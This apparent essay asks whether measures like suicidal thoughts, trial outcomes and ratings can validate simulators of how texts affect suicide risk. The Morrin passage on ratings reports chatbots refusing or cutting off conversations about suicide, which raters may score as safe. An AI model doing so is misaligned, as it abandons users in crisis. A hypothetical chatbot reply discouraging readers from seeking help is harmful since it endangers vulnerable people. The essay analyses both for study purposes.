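Psychiatrists often describe suicide as the end of a sequence that starts with distress and moves through suicidal thoughts, a plan and an attempt. SAMHSA (2026), the American agency that runs the national survey on drug use and mental health, estimates that 54.6 million adults had some mental illness in 2025, which is a rough measure of distress. The survey also covers suicidal thoughts, plans and attempts, and death records cover suicides. Publicnow, which reposts government press releases, has the survey's 2023 figures, and NIMH, the American mental health research institute, gives the number of suicides for that year.

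| United States | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with serious thoughts of suicide | 12.8 million | 14.3 million | 13.9 million |
| Adults who made a plan | 3.7 million | 4.6 million | 4.9 million |
| Adults who attempted suicide | 1.5 million | 2.2 million | 2.3 million |
| Attempts per 100 adults with thoughts | 12 | 15 | 17 |
| Suicide deaths, all ages | 49,316 | 48,824 | 48,789 (provisional) |
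| Attempts per death | 30 | 45 | 47 |

Between 2023 and 2024, reported suicide attempts rose by almost half while deaths fell by 1 per cent. Anyone who had predicted 2024 deaths from reported attempts, using the 2023 ratio of 30 attempts per death, would have overestimated them by about 23,000. Either attempts became much less deadly in a single year or, more likely, the survey estimate changed for reasons that had little to do with how many people attempted suicide.

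The proportion of people with suicidal thoughts who go on to attempt suicide varies even more between studies. Jollant and Leon (2024), in *Suicidal transition rates and their predictors in the adult general population*, analysed seven French telephone surveys conducted between 2000 and 2021, with 133,827 respondents. On average, 7.7 per cent of people who had thought about suicide in the past year had also attempted it in that year. The figure was 4.5 per cent in 2005 and 11.9 per cent in 2014. Jollant and Leon caution against giving these differences much weight, because a small change in the reported rate of either thoughts or attempts has a large effect on the ratio. They also cite a review of 18 studies that followed people over time, in which the rate ranged from 2.6 to 37 per cent.

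The rate of attempts among people with suicidal thoughts varies partly because it differs between groups. In the French surveys it was 13.8 per cent among people aged 18 to 25 and 4.8 per cent among those aged 56 to 75, and the odds were 11 times as high for people who had attempted suicide before. SAMHSA's figures for 2025 imply about 28 attempts per 100 people with serious thoughts among Americans aged 12 to 17, compared with 17 among adults. Some of the variation also comes from the wording of the questions, since the French interviewers asked about any thoughts of suicide and the American survey counts only serious ones.

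The last step, from suicidal thoughts to suicide, is the most uncertain. McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019), in *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, pooled 71 studies. In the studies that followed people over time, for about nine years on average, 0.3 per cent of people with suicidal thoughts in non-psychiatric settings later died by suicide, compared with 3.9 per cent of psychiatric patients with such thoughts.

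Many people also seem to skip stages. About 60 per cent of those who died in McHugh's studies had not expressed suicidal thoughts when assessed. *Which youth with suicidal ideation will go on to make a suicide attempt?* (Dobin and Brent, 2026) cites a study of American soldiers in which 67.5 per cent of those who attempted suicide had denied such thoughts at their last assessment. In a German survey, *Prevalence, Onset, and Course of Suicidal Behavior Among Adolescents and Young Adults*, 24 per cent of the young people who had attempted suicide reported no thoughts or plan, though that was only 8 people. Some probably hid their thoughts. Others may have had none at the time, because, according to Dobin and Brent, the move from thoughts to action can take 12 hours or less. A questionnaire a week after reading would miss a crisis that began and ended on the first evening.

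Self-harm without suicidal intent is another possible proxy. SAMHSA began asking adolescents about it in 2025, when 11.2 per cent said they had hurt themselves in this way, 2.9 per cent were unsure and 5.6 per cent did not want to say. A text that made reluctant teenagers more willing to answer could raise the reported rate by half without any increase in self-harm. This problem is separate from the false-positive floor, and carefully worded questions would not remove it.

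### Two texts that fool the proxy

The number of suicide attempts is the number of people with suicidal thoughts multiplied by the share of them who attempt suicide, plus the attempts by people who had no such thoughts. A text can change any of these three numbers. Suppose a million people read each of two texts and, for simplicity, that nobody attempts suicide without thinking about it first. Text A is a bleak essay that leads many people to think about suicide briefly, with no intention of acting. Text B is a chatbot's reply that upsets few people but discourages readers who already have suicidal thoughts from talking to anyone.

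| Per million readers, over a year | Thoughts | Attempts | Attempts per 100 with thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 50,000 | 5,000 | 10 |
| Text A | 100,000 | 5,000 | 5 |
| Text B | 50,000 | 10,000 | 20 |

A study that measured suicidal thoughts would make Text A look alarming and Text B look harmless. If a developer validated a simulator against that study, a simulator that wrongly ranked Text A as more harmful than Text B would get a perfect score.

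The numbers are invented, but researchers have found conversion rates in different populations that span 5, 10 and 20 per cent. There is some evidence that different factors lead people to have suicidal thoughts and to act on them. Jollant and Leon describe American research in which depression was associated with having suicidal thoughts but not with acting on them, whereas agitation and poor impulse control were associated with acting. In the French surveys, too, current major depression made no significant difference to whether people with suicidal thoughts went on to an attempt. Other studies have found different results.

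### Prentice's conditions

Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial measures tumour growth instead of survival. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice defined a proxy, which trial researchers call a surrogate endpoint, as valid if testing whether the treatment affects the proxy is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of the methods developed since, states the conditions he derived from this definition in terms of how fast patients reach the outcome. They can be stated more simply for a yes-or-no outcome. Let Z be whether the reader gets the text, S the proxy and T the harmful outcome.

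- The proxy predicts the outcome: P(T | S) ≠ P(T).
- Among people with the same value of the proxy, the text makes no further difference to the outcome: P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).
- The text's effect on the proxy changes the average risk of the outcome: E[P(T | S) | Z] ≠ E[P(T | S)].

The last condition excludes cases where effects cancel, such as when a text calms some readers and upsets others by amounts that leave the average risk unchanged. The second condition is the hardest to meet, and both invented texts violate it. Among readers with suicidal thoughts, the probability of an attempt is 10 per cent without a text, 5 per cent after Text A and 20 per cent after Text B.

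To test whether a milder outcome can stand in for a harmful one, a developer can predict the harmful outcome from the text and the milder outcome together, then check whether the text still improves the prediction. This requires data on the harmful outcome, which the developer lacks. It is also harder to show that the text has no remaining effect than to show that it has one, because a small study will usually find no significant effect even when one exists.

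Even a large study could mislead. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, explain that randomising the treatment does not rule out shared causes of the proxy and the harmful outcome, because researchers do not randomise the proxy. For example, losing a job in the week after reading may by itself increase both a reader's suicidal thoughts and their risk of an attempt. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for planning trials, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but "of limited usefulness in practice".

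### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve a proxy that predicts the outcome and still make the outcome worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. The standard example is a drug for irregular heartbeats. Patients with these irregularities died of heart problems more often. The drug reduced the irregularities and regulators approved it, but later trials found that it significantly increased deaths from heart problems.

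Shafie Khorassani and colleagues list three ways this can happen, and each has a plausible equivalent for text. The treatment may have a direct effect on the outcome that outweighs its effect through the proxy. For example, a soothing reply might reduce a reader's distress but also persuade them to cancel a doctor's appointment. Something unmeasured, like the lost job, may influence both the proxy and the outcome, so that the link between them is not causal. Or the treatment may improve the proxy for some people and worsen the outcome for others.

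The last of these is easy to miss in averages. Suppose that among a million readers, 40,000 have passing suicidal thoughts and 10,000 have persistent ones, and that 1,000 of the first group and 4,000 of the second would attempt suicide. A comforting reply ends the suicidal thoughts of half the first group, which prevents 500 attempts. But the persistent group finds the reply dismissive, and 5,000 of them attempt suicide instead of 4,000. The number of people with suicidal thoughts falls from 50,000 to 30,000, while the number of attempts rises from 5,000 to 5,500.

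A better proxy would separate the two groups. Dobin and Brent reviewed 52 studies of young people and found that the strongest predictors of an attempt were features of the suicidal thoughts, such as a plan or intent, long duration and difficulty controlling them. In McHugh's analysis, people with a plan had 8.5 times the odds of suicide, compared with 3.2 times for people with suicidal thoughts in general, though only four studies looked at plans. A developer who can measure only one thing should probably measure thoughts with a plan or intent, even though there will be fewer cases.

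For stronger evidence that a proxy works, statisticians collect many past trials that measured both the proxy and the outcome, and estimate how often the effects on the two go in the same direction. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues extend the method to subgroups, because a proxy may be reliable for one kind of patient and not for another. They also show that a strong correlation is not enough if effects are small, which matters here because most texts have little effect on most people. If the effects of texts on thoughts and on attempts follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a correlation of 0.9, they go in opposite directions for about 14 per cent of texts. With a correlation of 0.5, they do so for a third. Building such a collection for texts would take dozens of trials with tens of thousands of readers each.

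### Antidepressants and young people

The most thoroughly examined proxy for suicide is suicidal thinking or behaviour, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to assess antidepressants. In 2004 its analysts pooled manufacturers' trials in children and adolescents and found that this outcome was 1.95 times as frequent among patients on an antidepressant as among those on placebo (95 per cent confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98). No suicides occurred in these trials, according to a 2026 account in *Regulation*, a magazine of the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank.

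Since 2005, antidepressants in the United States have carried a boxed warning, the FDA's strongest, about suicidal thoughts and behaviour in young patients. The FDA then examined 372 placebo-controlled trials with 99,231 adults. Reviewers classified every event without knowing who had taken the drug. The effect depended on age. According to Psychiatric Times, the odds of suicidal thoughts or behaviour on the drug were 1.62 times those on placebo for people aged 18 to 24, 0.79 times for those 25 to 64, and 0.37 times for older patients. The FDA extended the warning to everyone under 25, although the confidence interval for the 18 to 24 group, 0.97 to 2.71, just included 1, which would mean no effect.

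*In Defense of the Boxed Warning* (Stone, Mosholder and Hammad, 2026) gives an odds ratio of 2.3 for suicide attempts alone in adults under 25. All three authors used to work for the FDA, and two of them co-wrote the adult analysis. Attempts are closer to death than thoughts are, and they showed a larger increase than thoughts and behaviour combined. This makes it harder to dismiss the finding as patients on the drug merely talking more about their thoughts.

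These trials showed that antidepressants cause some young patients to have suicidal thoughts or behaviour in the weeks after they start treatment, since randomisation makes any other explanation of a doubling unlikely. They did not show whether the drugs cause more suicides than they prevent. If 5,000 young patients had taken an antidepressant in the trials, the absence of suicides would have shown only that the risk of suicide was below about 60 in 100,000, four times the American rate for a whole year.

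Researchers have since disagreed about the warning's effects. Khan and colleagues, in the *Regulation* article, blame it for 2,365 excess deaths among children and 3,593 among young adults. They argue that doctors feared lawsuits, diagnosed depression less often and left young people untreated. If they are right, the proxy and the true outcome moved in opposite directions, and regulators caused thousands of deaths by acting on the proxy.

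Stone and colleagues reply that the timing is wrong. Youth prescriptions fell by 20 per cent between the warning and the end of 2007, and in the same period suicide rates fell by 46 per cent among girls aged 10 to 14 and by 30 per cent among those aged 15 to 19. The steep rise among girls came in 2013 and 2014, when prescriptions were increasing. Their objection is strong, but the size of those falls depends heavily on the starting year. In their table, girls' suicide rates were unusually high in 2004. Compared with 2003, the 2007 rates were only about 5 per cent lower for the younger group and 8 per cent lower for the older.

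Soumerai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings*, found 34 studies of what followed the warnings, 11 of which met their standards for research design. Stone and colleagues object that studies of this kind compare national trends before and after the warning, which can't isolate its effect, and that some use unvalidated proxies of their own. Dawson and Pies (October 2026), in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, conclude that the drugs protect adults overall and do not increase completed suicide in younger people. The same month, the British regulator, the MHRA, announced new safety information for patients after its own review.

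Experts still disagree about whether acting on the proxy prevented deaths or caused them, even though regulators had randomised trials, blinded classification of events and two decades of follow-up. No text has been studied nearly as well. The age gradient also matters for reader simulators, because a simulator that matched the average adult's response to the drug would have missed an increase in risk among the young.

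### What rich records can predict

Another approach is to predict suicide directly from what is known about each person, without a proxy. Hospitals and insurers have tried this with far more information than a chatbot usually has. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or self-harm. Most of the models used health records or national registers.

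In studies that followed whole groups of patients, the models had a sensitivity of 45 per cent for suicide and a specificity of 95 per cent, so they put more than half of the people who died in the low-risk group. The positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who died by suicide, depends on the base rate. It was 6 per cent in these studies, where 0.7 per cent of patients died by suicide in a year. For the general population, Spittal and colleagues use a rate of 0.01 per cent a year, or 100 deaths per million people. A model with the same accuracy would flag 45 of the 100 people who die and about 50,000 others, so about 1 flagged person in 1,100 would die by suicide that year.

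The models did better at predicting suicide or self-harm in groups with higher base rates. Spittal and colleagues calculate predictive values for a flag that multiplies the odds by 10, which is about the best result in their analysis. Among patients treated in hospital for self-harm, 17 per cent of those flagged for suicide would die by suicide, and 66 per cent of those flagged for repeated self-harm would harm themselves again. They still judge the models too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment, and no better than older risk questionnaires. They rated only 3 of the 53 studies as having a low risk of bias.

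The design of the test also affects how accurate a model appears. Some researchers compare people who harmed themselves with a selected group who did not, often in equal numbers. Models for self-harm had a sensitivity of 82 per cent in these studies and 46 per cent in studies that followed whole groups. A simulator's sensitivity would probably look similarly high if it were tested on a balanced set of harmed and unharmed readers.

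Predicting suicidal thoughts well also does not guarantee predicting suicide deaths well. In *The use of machine learning on administrative and survey data*, Somé, Noormohammadpour and Lange (2024) reviewed 104 studies, measuring performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random person who had the outcome above a random person who did not. With administrative data, such as health records, the average AUC was 0.92 for suicidal thoughts and 0.80 for deaths. With survey data, the averages were closer, at 0.80 and 0.75. The averages come from different studies of different people, so this comparison is rough.

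A model with a low predictive value can still be well calibrated, for example if it correctly gives each flagged person a 1 in 1,100 chance of suicide. Predictive value reflects how well the available information separates people who will die by suicide from those who won't. Even detailed medical records do this poorly, and a reader simulator that has seen only a few messages will usually do worse. In McHugh's non-psychiatric studies, suicidal thoughts predicted suicide with a sensitivity of 22 per cent and a specificity of 96 per cent. If what people tell a chatbot is about as informative, an expression of suicidal thoughts raises a person's yearly risk of suicide from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,800, and 78 of every 100 people who die by suicide would not have expressed any.

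Chatbots may have an advantage because people write to them during a crisis, while a hospital record may be months old. It is unclear whether this improves prediction. A guardrail also needs less accuracy than a hospital if its response to a flag is minor. A hospital can't admit 1,100 people to reach one who would have died, but it could be reasonable for a chatbot to give 1,100 people a more careful reply.

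A guarantee is harder still, because it needs the attributable risk, which is the reader's risk with the text minus their risk without it. A reader with a yearly risk of 1 in 1,800 has a monthly risk of about 46 in a million. If the simulator's estimate of the monthly risk is off by a tenth with the text but accurate without it, the error is about 4.6 in a million, which is larger than an attributable risk of 3 in a million.

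### Laboratory tasks and clinicians' ratings

Psychologists also use laboratory stand-ins for self-harm. In some, volunteers choose how much mild discomfort to accept. Others measure how quickly people associate themselves with words about death. These tasks are quick, and researchers can randomly assign which text volunteers read beforehand. They might also capture something that questions about suicidal thoughts miss. Jollant and Leon cite a meta-analysis in which tests of inhibition and risky decision-making distinguished people who had attempted suicide from those who had only thought about it, but did not distinguish those who had only thought about it from those who had not. Such a task could in principle detect Text B.

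But these results compare different people, and to check a simulator we need to know what happens when a text changes one person's score. A text might make volunteers more impulsive for ten minutes without affecting what they do at home. Researchers would have to show that texts that change task scores also change later self-harm. To meet Prentice's conditions, they would also have to show that the texts don't affect self-harm other than through what the task measures. Laboratory measures of aggression have the same problem. Until researchers show this, a laboratory task can suggest which texts deserve a closer look, but a null result is very weak evidence of safety.

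Clinicians' ratings of text are further from the harmful outcome because they don't measure how any reader responds. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript. Two users can write similar things in very different states, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least. Harm can also build up over hundreds of exchanges, through lost sleep or withdrawal from other people, even if a rater would not mark any single reply as unsafe.

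Ratings could also produce a surrogate paradox, in which a refusal improves a chatbot's safety rating but leaves some users worse off. Many chatbots end the conversation or refuse to continue when suicide comes up, and a rater who sees only that reply may well score it as safe. Morrin and colleagues note that in psychotherapy an imposed ending is associated with poorer outcomes, and that on crisis lines a lost connection can interrupt a caller's recovery. They add that this doesn't prove any particular chatbot rule harmful.

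Morrin and colleagues propose measuring people directly after short conversations, including how certain they are of a belief, whether they would consider evidence against it, how agitated they feel and how they sleep that night. They also want patients to donate transcripts that researchers can link to health records. The linked records would eventually show which short-term measures predict harm.

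### When a proxy is good enough

Developers can use a proxy to rank texts by risk if the texts probably work in the same way on similar readers and the proxy differs greatly between them. Two versions of a crisis reply that differ by one sentence meet these conditions fairly well. If one version leaves five times as many readers with suicidal thoughts and a plan, a developer should send the other. An essay and a chatbot's reply don't meet the conditions, because they may affect different steps between distress and death. The ranking is more trustworthy if several proxies give the same order, especially if one of them is close to suicide death, as suicide attempts were in the antidepressant trials. The ranking should also hold separately for young readers and for readers already at risk.

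A proxy may not be enough to estimate the probability of death. Suppose a text causes suicidal thoughts in 1,000 more readers per million. Published estimates of the share of people with suicidal thoughts who go on to attempt suicide range from 2.6 to 37 per cent, which would mean 26 to 370 more attempts. At 30 to 47 attempts per death, that would mean 0.6 to 12 more deaths, a twentyfold range from only two uncertain rates. Those rates also describe people whose suicidal thoughts arose without the text. If the text works like Text A, it causes no extra deaths. If it also pushes people who already had suicidal thoughts towards acting on them, the number could be well above 12.

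## Which experiments are ethical, and what have they shown?

Researchers wouldn't need proxies if they could randomly assign people to read a text or not and then count how many hurt themselves, but they can't do this for the most dangerous texts. If a simulator predicts that an essay will lead some readers to suicide, no ethics committee would approve showing it to half of a group of volunteers to test the prediction, even if every volunteer agreed.

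### Which comparisons are allowed

Medical ethics generally permits a randomized trial when informed people don't know which option is better for the participants, a condition called equipoise. Researchers may therefore compare two crisis messages if nobody knows which works better, or compare a message they expect to help with no message. They may also cause mild, passing discomfort. *Research with adolescents who engage in non-suicidal self-injury* accepts briefly lowering participants' mood in some studies, if researchers can reverse the effect and the benefits outweigh the risks.

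The evidence is lopsided because permitted trials include only texts that someone expected to be harmless or helpful. A simulator could match the results of every trial and still be wrong about the texts that nobody would test.

Permitted trials can still measure some harm. Sometimes a text that experts expected to help does damage. Researchers can also measure the harm of a text that people already receive by replacing it for some of them. Suppose a chatbot gives a standard reply to users in distress, and its developer writes a new one that should be safer. The developer sends the new reply to a random half of these users. Later, 2,000 people in that half hurt themselves, compared with 2,300 in the other half, so the old reply led to about 300 more cases than the new one. Nobody received a worse reply than they would have without the trial.

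### Does asking about suicide raise the risk?

Talking with patients about suicide often reduces their distress and suicidal thoughts. Ethics committees still often worry that asking participants about suicide could put the idea into their heads, though the evidence is mostly against this. In a 2015 survey described in *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide*, 65 per cent of committee members feared that suicide research might increase participants' risk.

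*Identifying Ethical Issues in Mental Health Research with Minors Adolescents* describes the best evidence, a randomized trial of screening in schools by Gould and colleagues. Students who were asked about suicide were no more likely to report suicidal thoughts than students who weren't. Among students with depression, substance use or a past suicide attempt, those who were asked were less distressed than those who weren't.

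This is a good reason to let researchers ask about suicide, but weak evidence about text in general. A few questions from a researcher who can arrange help have little in common with a three-hour conversation with a chatbot at night. School trials are also too small to exclude harm to a few people in a million. One commentator has argued that committees should consider the risk that a single participant might attempt suicide after being asked. No trial could rule that out, but a committee that weighs this risk should also consider that the questions might prevent an attempt.

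If the questions do help people, a trial that asks both groups about suicidal thoughts every week may lower the risk in both, and so underestimate a text's effect on readers whom nobody is checking on. Taking outcomes from health records avoids this problem.

### Consent and minors

Researchers normally ask people for consent before assigning them to a group in a trial. *Zelen design clinical trials* (Simon, Shortreed and DeBar, 2021) explains why this can distort the results of a trial of outreach. People who agree to take part are more motivated than the rest, and those who agree and then get nothing may be disappointed enough to do worse. In 1979 the statistician Marvin Zelen proposed assigning people first and then asking for consent only from those who are offered something new. People who continue with their usual care are not told about the study.

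American rules for government-supported research allow researchers to assign people to groups without their consent if the assignment adds no more than minimal risk, the study would be impracticable otherwise, and participants' rights and welfare don't suffer. Where appropriate, researchers must also inform people afterwards. Offering something that will probably help, on top of normal care, can meet these conditions, but showing people a text of doubtful safety usually can't. The drawback is that people in the comparison group never get the chance to refuse.

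Minors are harder to study because researchers usually need a parent's permission, and teenagers who hide their self-harm from their parents are likely to stay out. A European school study, SEYLE, planned to identify students at risk, release them from the study and send them to support services. This rule is humane, but it means the study can't observe what would have happened to those students. Most of the trials below enrolled only adults, and the antidepressant trials showed that results for adults may not hold for young people.

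### Companies already vary the text

Chatbot companies change what their models write to hundreds of millions of people and test which versions users prefer, generally without ethics committee review. American consent rules apply to government-supported research but usually not to a company testing its own product. It seems odd that a university needs months of review to compare two crisis messages when a company can replace one with the other overnight.

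The objection is partly right. Switching everyone overnight is no safer for users than giving the new version to a random half of them, and the company learns much less from it. But the lack of review does not justify assigning people to a version that the company expects to be worse. It also doesn't settle whether a company may link conversations to medical records, which most users would never expect.

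Public services also sometimes run experiments that don't require ethics approval or consent. *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans* (Reger, Legler and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which the US Department of Veterans Affairs randomly varied who signed its letters to 102,709 people who had contacted its crisis line. The department's rules classed the evaluation as "nonresearch", so the team needed neither an ethics committee's approval nor the veterans' consent. The experiment is easy to defend because both versions were kind letters that the team expected to help.

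### The Suicide Prevention Outreach Trial

The most useful trial for checking a reader simulator is one in which the researchers expected to help people and probably harmed some of them. The Suicide Prevention Outreach Trial (SPOT) tested support that reached patients mainly through online messages. Its plan appears in Simon, Beck and colleagues (2016), in *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*. Each week a program searched the records of large American health systems for adults who had said on a routine depression questionnaire that they thought about death or self-harm on more than half of days. It assigned them at random, before anyone contacted them, to one of three groups:

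- Usual care, with no contact from the researchers.
- Care management, in which a clinician sent messages to assess the patient's risk and encourage follow-up appointments.
- Skills training, an online programme with videos about mindfulness, painful emotions, acting against urges and paced breathing, with messages from a coach.

The researchers offered patients in the last two groups up to a year of support, which they could refuse. The skills came from dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), which had reduced repeated self-harm among volunteers in earlier trials. The researchers planned for 6,500 people per group, enough to detect a 25 per cent fall in suicide attempts.

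Ethics committees doubted that a trial of suicidal patients could count as minimal risk. The researchers replied that the patients' existing risk was separate from any risk the study added. Patients in usual care would get the same care as they would have without the trial. Some people also worried that the programmes might increase the risk. The researchers replied that both programmes derived from effective treatments and that patients could decline them.

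The trial assigned 18,882 people between March 2015 and September 2018. The researchers followed them for 18 months using health and death records rather than questionnaires. *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022) reports that, of the 18,644 people with follow-up data, 540 harmed themselves and 45 of those 540 died. A hazard ratio compares the rates at which events occur in two groups, so 1.29 means the rate was 29 per cent higher in one group than in the other.

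| Group | People analysed | People who harmed themselves | Hazard ratio against usual care (97.5 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 6,187 | 162 | |
| Care management | 6,230 | 172 | 1.07 (0.84 to 1.37) |
| Skills training | 6,227 | 206 | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.64) |

The evidence that skills training did harm is moderate, because the interval for its hazard ratio only just excludes 1. The evidence against the hoped-for 25 per cent fall is much stronger, because that would be a hazard ratio of 0.75, which is well outside both intervals.

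Patients with a coach might also have been more willing to seek treatment or admit that an injury was deliberate, which would raise recorded self-harm without any real increase. The researchers had planned two checks for this. When they counted only self-harm that led to death or a hospital stay, which is harder to miss, the hazard ratio for skills training was 1.34 (0.94 to 1.91). When they included injuries that the records did not clearly label as self-harm, it was 1.17 (0.97 to 1.41). Both intervals include 1, but better recording would not explain why the most severe events rose at least as much. Care management also put patients in touch with staff, usually for longer, but recorded self-harm increased little in that group. Skills training therefore probably did increase self-harm.

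Nobody knows what caused the harm. *Population-based outreach to prevent suicidal behavior among outpatients reporting frequent suicidal ideation* (Simon and Shortreed, 2021) reports that 39 per cent of those offered skills training ever used it, and only 2 per cent were still using it after nine months. *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory, 2022) reports that the risk was highest among people who started either programme and stopped within three months, and lowest among those who actively declined. The researchers, quoted by the National Elf Service, suggested that some patients were dissatisfied with such limited help and became "more discouraged". That is plausible, but people may also have stopped because they were getting worse. The researchers also could not identify who was most vulnerable to skills training, because its effect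 did not differ clearly by site, diagnosis or how often patients had suicidal thoughts.

The safety monitoring went wrong. One health system's ethics committee had ruled that the interim checks could not use the outcomes of people who refused a programme. Only people who had been offered one could refuse, and those who did had the lowest risk, so leaving them out made the programmes look more dangerous. At the last check, in 2019, the statisticians saw a warning of harm. When they added the refusers back, the evidence of harm fell below the agreed threshold, and the safety board let the trial continue. The final analysis, which used full records and included every patient, still found harm.

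A much smaller trial of similar skills had the opposite result. In *Pragmatic randomised controlled trial of two brief community practice-based interventions for self-harm*, Lockwood, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) studied 82 people who had asked a British charity for help. After six weekly video sessions teaching DBT skills, participants rated how often they harmed themselves at 2.1 out of 10, compared with 4.0 on the waiting list, though 12 of the 32 people on the waiting list dropped out. But these participants wanted help and got an hour a week with a person, whereas SPOT sent brief messages to everyone who qualified. Simon and Shortreed asked whether their team had skipped a step between trials of a few hundred willing patients and one of nearly 19,000.

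### Could a simulator have predicted it?

SPOT would be a good test because experts wrongly expected skills training to reduce self-harm. A developer could give a simulator the programme's messages and video scripts, along with patient descriptions like those in the records, and have it predict how many people in each group would harm themselves. A simulator that only reproduced clinical opinion would predict fewer cases with skills training. One that predicted about 160 cases with usual care and 200 with skills training would have picked up an effect that the trial's designers didn't expect.

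The 162 cases in usual care are enough to estimate the absolute rate of recorded self-harm to within about 15 per cent, so the trial is a demanding test of a simulator's calibration for patients like these. The effect of the programme is much less certain. Skills training had 44 more cases than usual care, but chance typically shifts such a difference by about 19, so the true excess could be anywhere from about 6 to 82. A simulator's estimate of the attributable risk could therefore be several times too high or too low and still agree with the trial.

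One correct prediction could also be luck, since a coin toss gets the direction right half the time. Correctly predicting ten surprising trials in a row would be convincing, because guessing would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts, but trials of this size are rare. The SPOT results have also been public since 2022, so a model may have seen them in training. A fair test needs results published after the model's training data ended or not yet published. One candidate is the trial planned in *Exploring the Impact of the Caring Contacts Intervention*, which tests supportive text messages with 510 American veterans and service members and measures suicidal urges and the wish to live. A developer could publish a forecast before the results come out.

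SPOT was too small to show much about deaths alone. Its three groups had 45 deaths in total, an average of 15 each, so a 29 per cent rise would mean only four or five more deaths in a group. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting that would take about 88,000 people per group, 14 times as many as SPOT had in each. The trial also tested year-long programmes, so its results can't show which message, if any, caused harm. Its patients spoke English, had health insurance and used an online patient portal. According to the SPRC's *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention*, they all had access to specialist care, which many people who confide in a chatbot lack.

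### Caring letters and text messages

The longest line of experiments on text and suicide began with the American psychiatrist Jerome Motto, who sent short letters of concern over five years to former psychiatric patients who had refused further treatment. *One Size Does Not Fit All* reports that these patients died by suicide less often than patients who got no letters. If so, short letters from a near-stranger can change a very rare outcome, and a reader simulator should be able to represent that effect.

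Later trials are less clear. *Caring contacts for suicide prevention*, by Skopp, Smolenski and colleagues, combined six trials with 6,218 people and found fewer suicide attempts after a year, but the effect on deaths could have been in either direction. *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt*, by Homan, Marciniak and colleagues (2026), covers a wider range of help for people who had already attempted suicide, including brief therapy. In 23 trials, this help reduced the odds of another attempt by 28 per cent (odds ratio 0.72, 95 per cent interval 0.54 to 0.95). Adjusting for small unpublished trials weakened the odds ratio to 0.84 (0.61 to 1.15), although Homan and colleagues think the adjustment is unreliable here. SPOT enrolled nearly twice as many people as all 36 trials in their review combined. A simulator that learned mainly from the many small trials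 would probably overestimate how much supportive messages help.

*Efficacy of a short message service brief contact intervention (SMS-SOS)* (Stevens, Sperandei and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial of 804 people in Sydney whom hospitals had treated for self-harm. One group received nine automated text messages over a year, which expressed concern and gave support line numbers. Over two years, this group had 22 per cent fewer hospital visits for self-harm per person than the comparison group. But the share of people who returned at least once was almost the same, 24.1 per cent with the messages and 25.3 per cent without. The messages may have reduced how often people returned without affecting whether they did, or a few very frequent visitors may have ended up in the comparison group by chance. A simulator that predicted only whether a reader would harm themselves again would miss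 any reduction in how often they did.

All four suicides in the Sydney trial occurred in the group without messages. If the messages made no difference, that would still happen about 8 per cent of the time. The team also left out people who declined the messages, while people in the comparison group had nothing to decline, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

Reger and colleagues' experiment with veterans found almost no difference between letters signed by a fellow veteran and letters signed by a clinician. Within a year, 3,489 of about 47,000 people who received the veteran's letters attempted suicide, compared with 3,567 of about 47,000 who received the clinician's. The trial was large enough to detect a difference of about 11 per cent, so it is a useful check on a simulator's ranking. A simulator that strongly preferred either signature would be wrong. The experiment doesn't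 show whether the letters themselves helped, because the comparison group without letters, mostly earlier callers, was not randomly assigned.

Whether an intervention appears to work can depend on the outcome chosen. Stevens and colleagues report that a trial of text messages to American military personnel found no significant effect on suicide attempts. The Clearinghouse for Military Family Readiness, apparently summarising the same trial, reports no effect on its main outcomes but fewer attempts. *Methods and efficacy of social support interventions in preventing suicide* reports that ten trials together found about half as many suicides among people who received support, while 14 trials found no significant fall in attempts. The two sets of trials only partly overlap, so the contrast may mean little. Still, a developer should choose the outcome before running the simulator, because otherwise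 almost any forecast could be matched to some result.

### Randomized studies of chatbot use

Researchers have also begun to randomize how people use chatbots. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a trial that OpenAI and MIT ran together, with an ethics committee's approval, informed consent and research questions registered in advance. The researchers paid participants 100 dollars and randomly assigned them to a text chatbot, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The four main outcomes were loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

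*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports on a four-week trial with 981 participants. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, whichever type they had. But the researchers did not randomize how much people used it, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. With about 330 people for each type of chatbot, the trial could detect differences in average loneliness of about a fifth of a standard deviation. A simulator could reasonably be tested on differences of that size.

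The trial could not have detected self-harm. At American rates, fewer than one of the 981 participants would be expected to attempt suicide in four weeks, and the chance of even one death would be about 1 in 100. Self-harm was not a main outcome, and loneliness is a distant proxy for suicide. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial compares versions of a chatbot and doesn't measure the effect of having one.

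### Releasing safer versions in stages

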